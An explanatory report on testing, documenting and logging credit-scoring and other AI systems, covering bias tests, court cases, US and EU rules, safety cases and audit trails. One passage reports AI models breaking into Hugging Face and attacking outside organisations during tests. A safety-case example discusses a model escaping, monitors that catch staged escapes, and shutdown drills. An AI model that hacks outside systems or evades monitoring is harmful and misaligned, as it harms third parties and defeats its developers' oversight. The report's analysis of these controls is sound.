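> In May we tested version 4 of the personal loan model on 2,000 of last year's applications and on loans made below the cut-off. The credit committee set the pass marks on 20 April, before testing began. Version 3 had failed on approval rates (0.75 against a minimum of 0.80). Version 4, which uses rent payments instead of time at address, reached 0.87, and 4.0% of accepted borrowers failed to repay. Staff found no wrong credit files in 300 applications. We rejected a cut-off of 580 because too many borrowers would default. We also rejected removing time at address without a replacement because the gap in approval rates was wider. Only 38 applicants were over 75, too few to compare by age, so we will collect more data and repeat that test by November. The head of credit risk, who did not work on the model, approved version 4 on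 21 May. One committee member voted against it because rent data are missing for 1 in 9 applicants.

Including the failed version, the untested age group and the dissenting vote makes the record more believable, because a reader can see what the committee knew and what it chose to do about it. The lender then adds the record to its technical documentation.

It should also list the events that trigger another test, such as a refitted model, a new supplier of credit data, a different kind of customer or a run of similar complaints. Defaults take months to appear, so it needs earlier warning signs too. If approvals for one group fall by several points in a month, the lender should find out why before it has any new repayment data.

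### Organisations that had not tested

South Wales Police used bought-in software, NeoFace Watch, to compare the faces of people in public places with watchlists. Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, took the force to court, partly over the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. He complained that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was.

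The lower court saw "an air of unreality" in this complaint because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). It emphasised that a public body must fulfil the duty before it adopts a policy and continuously afterwards, cannot delegate the duty, and must obtain relevant information it lacks. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the force still had to fulfil its own duty. The Law Gazette reported that the court found the force in breach on both occasions at issue and on an ongoing basis.

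The force had pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The court did not accept this as a substitute for testing, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The force's figures on false matches could not show whether the rate differed by sex or ethnic group. The system immediately deleted the data of people it did not match, so nobody knew how many people from each group had passed the cameras. Similarly, a lender that kept records only of the applicants it refused could not compare refusal rates between groups.

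Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the judgment as guidance on who has to test a government algorithm. Goulding (2021), in *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections*, concludes that public authorities cannot meet the duty by relying on a lack of evidence. The duty does not bind private lenders. It concerns the process more than the outcome, so a force that had tested its software, found a small difference and weighed it seriously might have complied.

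Private companies can face similar demands under consumer law. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly using facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the company did not test the system's accuracy before using it, although one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and did not track false matches afterwards. Staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, and false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Over five days, the system reported the same person more than 900 times in over 130 stores across the country, a pattern a basic check would have caught.

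Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. The order also required the company to test any other biometric security system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, and to stop using it if the company could not control the risks. Giving a better explanation to the people its staff stopped would not have resolved the FTC's complaint.

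The case closest to the running example is that of Earnest, an American student loan company that agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Until 2017, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

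The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, treats the lack of testing as a separate wrong. Earnest allegedly never tested its models for unequal effects, and designed a later model at least partly to reproduce the decisions of the earlier one. Its policy required that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received one. The attorney general alleged that these failures were unfair or deceptive under state consumer law. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

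The case also concerned explanations. When staff refused an applicant manually, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that at times lacked factors the models used, such as school rank. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest must now check the accuracy of the reasons in every refusal notice, and it must also:

- test its lending models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee
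- keep an inventory of its models, with the training data, parameters, dates of use and test results for each
- keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and any later repayment history for each application
- appoint a team to oversee its algorithms, and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions.

### How far US federal law still looks at effects

Earnest settled a year before a major change in federal lending law. Disparate impact is the American term for discrimination by effect, where a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. Regulation B had recognised it since 1977 through an "effects test". A creditor could defend a harmful practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory practice could not reasonably meet as well. This gave lenders a legal reason to search for alternatives.

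On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, deleted references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces these changes to an executive order of April 2025.

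Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists BLDS and SolasAI among the plaintiffs. Both firms test lending models for bias, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts development group filed the other lawsuit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

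The plaintiffs argue that the act permits claims based on effects, so the bureau had no power to remove them. But the act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims, and the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Even if the plaintiffs win, the act protects creditors who in good faith followed a bureau rule that a court later strikes down. A lender therefore probably faces little federal liability for the unintended effects of a personal loan model while the rule stands.

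The change does not affect every federal law. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. States can also apply their own laws. Massachusetts based its claim about college default rates on the federal credit act, and that claim would be harder to bring now, but it based its claim that Earnest failed to test on state consumer law. In the EU, indirect discrimination by ethnic origin in services such as lending remains unlawful unless the lender can justify it.

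An American lender is better protected if it tests its model and acts on the result than if it avoids testing, even though a bad result could end up as evidence. A gap in approvals doesn't prove intent. But a court could find it suspicious if a lender saw a ratio of 0.75, had an equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.87 and kept the old one without giving a reason. A lender that doesn't test is also at legal risk in states that treat a failure to test as unfair.

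### What bank supervisors call validation

Banks have another reason to test, because supervisors worry about models that lose money. From 2011 the main US guidance was a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

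The new guidance describes validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and its limitations. It has three components:

| Component | What it involves | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examining the design, assumptions, choice of data and developers' tests | Why should time at an address predict repayment? |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparing outputs with what later happened | Did about 12% of people who scored around 550 fail to repay? |
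| Ongoing monitoring | Checking whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change | Has the default rate at each score moved? |

Explanation methods play a limited role here. The agencies mention interpretability measures and comparison with other models as practical ways to assess conceptual soundness when a theoretical review is difficult.

The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents that, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. A bank that buys a model should still validate it, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. The Court of Appeal took a similar position on the police software, but the duty in that case was binding.

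The American guidance is not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so it sets no specific standard for a lender that uses a language model to judge applications. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about such systems.

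A larger gap is that validation need not test for discrimination, because the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The lender's original model, which kept defaults at 4.0% but approved minority applicants at three-quarters of the other group's rate, could pass all three parts of a validation. A lender that wants to use its validation report as evidence of fairness has to add the group comparisons itself.

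### Whether other safeguards can make up for a weak explanation

If a complicated model predicts repayment much better than a readable one, a supervisor might accept it even though nobody can fully explain it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) considers when that would be reasonable. They wrote it for the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and advises financial supervisors around the world.

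Supervisors' existing guidelines ask banks to rate the riskiness of their models and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. A model that is hard to explain tends to get a high rating, so the rules require the most explainability where it is hardest to achieve. Banks that buy their models may also lack information about them. The 2011 American guidance let these banks compensate with more sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, but the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought model unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

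Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let supervisors waive part of the explainability standard on several conditions. The model must perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and its shortfall in explainability must be limited. The supervisor should also consider how much harm the model could do in its particular use. The bank would have to add safeguards, such as:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, including tests by outsiders
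- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stricter control of data and more human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it proves faulty.

For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest tighter limits, because an error could leave the bank short of money to cover its losses. A supervisor might allow complex models only for some kinds of lending, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

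The proposal makes sense for a supervisor who wants to know whether a bank will get its money back. Repayment can be measured, and a long record of accurate predictions is better evidence of a sound model than a plausible explanation of how it works. The performance condition also requires the bank to prove that its complicated model clearly outperforms a readable one.

It is much less convincing as an answer to the refused applicant. A bank supervisor can relax its own standards but cannot waive the GDPR's right to an explanation or Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that decisions that must be explained to customers usually call for a higher standard. Stability tests would also miss the clerk's typing error, because the model would return the same wrong score every time.

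Human oversight also needs testing before it can count as a safeguard. The lender could mix applications with known errors into its officers' ordinary work and record how many they catch. If officers approve the model's answer on nearly all of them, the lender can't rely on their review to make up for what the model doesn't explain.

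## Preparing the technical documentation

The lender's record of its May tests will help an authority only if someone can still find it years later, along with enough information about the model to understand it. Article 11 of the AI Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough information to judge whether it does. For credit scoring, this duty starts in December 2027 and falls on the lender if the lender built the model itself.

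### What the file must contain

Annex IV of the Act lists nine items:

| Item | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | The model's purpose and version, and what a loan officer sees on the screen |
| 2. Design, development and testing | Why the model predicts default, where the training data came from, and the test reports |
| 3. Capabilities and limits | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable harms, and how officers oversee the system |
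| 4. Choice of metrics | Why default rates and approval ratios are suitable measures for this model |
| 5. Risk management | Known risks, such as mixed-up credit files, and the measures against each |
| 6. Changes | The replacement of time at address by rent payments in version 4 |
| 7. Standards | The standards the lender followed, or a detailed description of what it did instead |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the signed statement that the system complies |
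| 9. Monitoring after launch | The plan for tracking approvals and defaults |

The second item includes the reasons for the main design choices, such as whether the lender aimed to minimise defaults or maximise profit. It also covers measures of "potentially discriminatory impacts" and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments extended this option to firms with fewer than 750 employees that also meet limits on turnover or assets. AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published guidance on writing and keeping the documentation.

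### Two entries about the same model

An entry in the file can prove that the lender carried out a check, or it can merely assert it. Here is one that proves it:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 approves minority applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for the largest ethnic group. |
| Test | We compared approval rates at the cut-off of 600. The credit committee set the pass mark of 0.80 on 20 April, before testing. |
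| Data | 2,000 of last year's applications for personal loans, drawn at random, 1,000 from each group. |
| Result | 535 minority applicants and 615 others approved. The ratio is 0.87, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.94. Version 3 failed with 0.75. |
| Limit | We did not compare other ethnic groups. Only 38 applicants were over 75, too few to compare by age. Rent data are missing for 1 in 9 applicants. |
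| Person responsible | The head of model testing signed the report on 14 May. The head of credit risk approved version 4 on 21 May. |

And here is one that asserts it:

> We have rigorously tested our model for bias in line with industry best practice. It treats all customers fairly, and we monitor it continuously.

An authority cannot check whether the second entry is true, because it gives no pass mark, number or date and names no one responsible. The authority could check the first entry by running version 4 on the same applications and counting the approvals.

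However, the test may become difficult to repeat because it uses data on ethnic origin. According to Orrick, the amended Act allows more organisations to use such data to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards that include prompt deletion. Once the lender has deleted the data, nobody can sort the applicants into groups again, so the lender should keep the test code and the number of approvals and defaults for each group and score band. Someone outside the development team could also repeat the calculation before the deletion and sign the result.

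### Instructions, procedures and retention

Article 13 entitles a bank that buys a model to instructions for use, but the bank does not automatically receive the technical file. The instructions must include the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider tested and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also cover human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect the system's logs.

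The bank should check whether these figures apply to its own customers. A model tested on salaried borrowers in one country may do badly on self-employed borrowers in another. The provider has to give results for particular groups only "when appropriate", so a careful buyer would require them in the contract.

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for work such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and a written account of who is responsible for what. Banks that comply with the governance rules in EU financial law count as having met most of Article 17, but they still need the Act's own procedures for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

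Written procedures are weak evidence unless records show that people followed them, as the allegations about the student lender Earnest's certification policy illustrate. An authority that wants to test a procedure should ask for the last few records made under it.

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The lender should also keep earlier versions of these documents. If an applicant complains about a refusal by version 3 of the system, a file that describes only version 4 will be little help.

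### Who decides that the system complies

Before launch, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, most providers of systems on the Annex III list, including credit scoring and recruitment, assess themselves. The lender would check its procedures, compare its technical file with the requirements and confirm that its development process matches the file. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark, the EU's general sign of product compliance.

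The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. The provider may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do these assessments. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that product law already requires, which often involves a notified body.

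A declaration for a credit-scoring model therefore shows that the lender considers its model compliant. No outsider has to read the technical documentation before the lender uses the model on applicants. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more Annex III systems, but it has to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A lender with such a system could specify in advance how often it will refit the model, on what data, and within what limits on accuracy and approval ratios.

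### What a harmonised standard adds

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure. European standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, set up a joint committee in 2021 to write them. A standard becomes legally useful when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider that follows such a standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof. Suppose a future standard on bias required lenders to compare approval rates and specified how many applicants the comparison needs. A lender that followed it would not have to argue that its method was adequate, because the authority would have to show that the model still did not meet the requirements. The presumption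 would not extend to anything outside the standard, such as mixed-up credit files.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert reports that its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard helps banks relatively little, because complying with their governance rules already satisfies most of Article 17. If any provider follows the standard, that is evidence that its procedures are orderly, but not that its model is accurate or fair.

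The standards that deal with those questions are further behind. As of 10 July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation, and those on bias and data quality were due to follow in September. After consultation, the committee must deal with the comments and the national members must vote.

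For now, a lender has to justify its own methods under items 4 and 7 of Annex IV. It may choose a measure of fairness that the final standard does not allow, which is another reason to keep the counts as well as the ratio. The delay would matter more to a company selling facial recognition, because without standards it cannot assess its own system.

The committee that writes the standards will largely decide what counts as sufficient proof. It includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards organisations' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

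### Documentation for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as most large language models, can perform many different tasks, and other companies build it into their own systems. Article 53 requires the developer to document the model's training, testing and evaluation results and provide this to the authorities on request. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. In addition, the developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale.

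Annex XI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists the contents of the authorities' file, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns the list into a Model Documentation Form, which marks each answer as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. A lender that builds a loan adviser on a language model can use the answers meant for companies, but they won't show how well the adviser handles loan applications, so the lender has to test that.

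The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers that the office expects developers to have their documentation ready.

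The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security failures during tests last summer. OpenAI's models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had attacked three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

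A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although some headlines called this an investigation. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission might answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of models they also offer to the public.

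Even complete documentation needs competent people to review it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the EU AI Office's planned staffing inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It explains how the test results in a technical file support that conclusion. A file can contain hundreds of results without this explanation. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have used safety cases for decades.

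The author starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A developer that wants to let its staff use a powerful new model might argue as follows:

- **Main claim:** staff can use the model without an unacceptable risk that it breaks into outside computers.
- **The model has no route to the internet.** Evidence: independent testers tried to find one for two weeks and failed.
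- **If it found a route, the company would notice.** Evidence: monitors detected 58 of 60 staged escapes.
- **The company could then stop it in time.** Evidence: timed drills of the shutdown system.

This layout makes weaknesses easier to find. A reader might ask whether the staged escapes resembled what a capable model would try, or whether the same fault could disable both the barrier and the monitors.

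*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. After the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, developers can hardly argue that their strongest models are unable to hack, so they have to rely more on the other arguments.

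OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also reported that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The figure is useful evidence for the last claim in the example, but it doesn't show that anyone would give the order in time.

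A company can also complete a safety case without finding the real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40% of the hazards open. Someone trying to prove that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. A company can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to attack the argument and recording what the team finds.

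### How good published documentation is

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, partly because of new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release. The index measures public disclosure, so a score does not show whether a company has an internal file or whether its model is good.

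Model cards are short documents that describe a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face. About three-quarters of the cards described the training, but fewer than one in five covered evaluation or limitations. Hobbyists and researchers with no legal duty to document anything wrote many of the cards, so a bank's file should be better. But a bank's developers face the same temptation to describe the training and neglect the rest, because they already know how they built a model and need extra work to find out where it fails.

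### Detecting a weak file

A file is out of date if it describes a version of the system that is no longer in use. An examiner can check this by comparing the version and date on the test report with those of the live system. If the lender refitted its model in September and the newest signed report is from May, nobody has documented a test of the current model. The list of changes under item 6 should show the refit. If that list is still empty after two years, either the model has not changed or nobody has recorded the changes.

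Boilerplate is text that would fit almost any system. One way to detect it is to replace "loan applicants" with "job applicants" and see whether the paragraph still makes sense. The assertion about rigorous testing and industry best practice still makes sense after the swap, so it is boilerplate. A sentence saying that 1 in 9 applicants lack rent data, by contrast, could only come from someone who had looked at the lender's data.

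A test that doesn't match the use is harder to spot, because the figures may be correct. American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documents reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. On this measure of accuracy, 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Part of the gap may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset.

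Anyone examining the lender's file should likewise compare the people, outcome and cut-off in each test with those in real use. If the lender's test predicted one missed payment instead of three months' arrears, or used a cut-off of 580, the result may be accurate but provide little information about the refused applicant.

A file in which every test passed is also suspicious, because developers usually reject some versions. The examiner can ask for the results of version 3, then pick a reported figure at random and watch the lender reproduce it from the stored data.

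## Keeping logs that can reconstruct a decision

The technical file describes version 3 of the lender's model, but it contains nothing about the applicant whom that version scored at 550. To reconstruct that decision, the lender needs an audit trail, meaning records that the system makes while it runs. Suppose the applicant complains a year after the refusal, when the lender has moved to version 4 and the credit agency's file on the applicant has changed. The lender can then explain the score only from what it stored when it made the decision.

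### The record of one refusal

| Field | Entry | What the lender can't prove without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 March, 14:32:07 | Which model, cut-off and legal rules applied |
| Inputs | Income 24,000; card use 85%; time at address 4 months | What the model scored |
| Sources of the inputs | Scan of the application form; the credit agency's report of 9 March | Whether a wrong figure came from the applicant, the clerk or the agency |
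| Model version | Version 3, with a fingerprint of the model file | That the model it reruns is the one that made the decision |
| Data versions | Data preparation code of 2 February; reference group of all last year's applicants | That card use was the main reason |
| Threshold | 600 | That a score of 550 meant refusal on that day |
| Output | 550, refused | That a rerun gives the original score |
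| Explanation given | The letter as sent, with the Shapley shares and the tested change to 45% card use | What it told the applicant |
| Human action | None before the refusal | Whether anyone with power to change the result had reviewed it |

If no officer reviewed the case, the last entry should read "none" rather than stay blank, because a blank could also mean that an officer reviewed the case and forgot to record the review. The reference group is easy to overlook, but the main reason for a refusal can depend on it.

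With the full record, the lender can replay the decision:

1. Load version 3 on a separate computer, with the software it originally ran on, so that the replay can't alter the stored originals.
2. Enter the stored inputs and confirm the score of 550.
3. Apply the cut-off of 600 and confirm the refusal.
4. Change card use to 45% and confirm the 604 that the letter promised.
5. Compare the inputs with their sources. The form says four years at the address, so enter 48 months instead of 4.

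Suppose the last run gives 562. The clerk made a mistake, and the lender has to correct it, but the applicant would have been below the cut-off anyway. If the lender had kept the score and the letter but not the model, it would have to admit the mistake without being able to show whether it changed the decision.

### What the AI Act requires and for how long

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Springlex, 2024). The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

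*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim about a system or who should write them. The criticism is fair for credit scoring, because a log containing only times, version numbers and scores might well satisfy Article 12, but nobody could reconstruct a refusal from it.

Standards may supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC's draft international standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements and an information model, a shared description of what log entries contain. This would help outsiders read logs from different suppliers. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025),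 the European adoption of the international text, gives June 2027 as the publication date. Lenders would then have less than six months before the logging duties start in December 2027.

Under Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, and the appliedAI Institute notes in its guide to record keeping that other laws may require a longer period. Banks must keep the logs with the documents they hold under financial services law, so their retention period may depend on those rules, whereas an employer that screens job applicants has no such rule.

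Six months is short compared with the time people have to bring a claim:

| Rule | Period | Starts with |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping records** | | |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | At least 6 months | The log |
| US Regulation B, consumer credit applications | 25 months | The notice of the decision |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | At least 3 years | The decision |
| **Bringing a claim** | | |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 5 years | The violation |
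| Damages under the GDPR, in Germany | 3 years | The end of the year in which the person learned of the violation |
| EU product liability | 3 years, usually within 10 years of the product's sale | The day the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible |

A lender that refused someone in Germany a loan on 9 March and kept its logs for only six months could delete them on 9 September. The person could still sue for damages more than three years after that. The lender would probably struggle to argue that six months suited the purpose of a system whose decisions people can challenge for years. It would also have lost the records it needed to defend itself. Under EU product liability rules, a court may presume a defect if a product lacked the logging that safety law requires. A sensible lender would keep the record until the longest relevant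 time limit has passed, plus a few months in case someone files a claim on the last day.

Colorado's three-year period is closer to the federal time limit but still ends two years before it. Because Colorado's law lets refused applicants ask which version of the system assessed them, a lender that updates its model several times a year has to record the version with each decision. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

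### Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida shows how late a request for data can come, and what can happen when a company holds a record but doesn't find it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

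Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed its video and sensor data into a file called a collision snapshot and uploaded it to Tesla, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts. Once Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion.

The Benavides family sued in April 2021 and Angulo in August 2022. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. If Tesla had kept such data for only six months, it could have deleted the file in October 2019. Even a three-year retention period would have ended in April 2022, before Angulo sued.

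Tesla handed over video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs but said it could not find a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla explained that it had searched its index for the identifiers of the car's Autopilot computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

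In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly then recovered the file for the plaintiffs. He opposed Tesla's proposal to turn on the Autopilot computer because starting it could overwrite the evidence. Working from a forensic copy instead, he found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash.

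The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding the file, trying to delete it and persuading a police investigator not to ask for it. They wanted the judge to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proved. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer later told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy".

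In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of intent. She ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on obtaining and analysing the data. She refused the harsher sanctions, partly because the plaintiffs had everything they had asked for three months before the trial.

It is less clear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui report an Autopilot engineer's testimony that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Electrek, whose account is strongly against Tesla, reports that the company produced the untouched file in May 2025, after the plaintiffs had sought its server logs. Both could be true if the servers held more than one copy.

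The recovered data showed that the car had detected a parked vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the same video showed the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The data could establish what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was to blame.

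In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the evidence about the missing data had prejudiced the jury, but Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Nobody can say how much that evidence added to the award.

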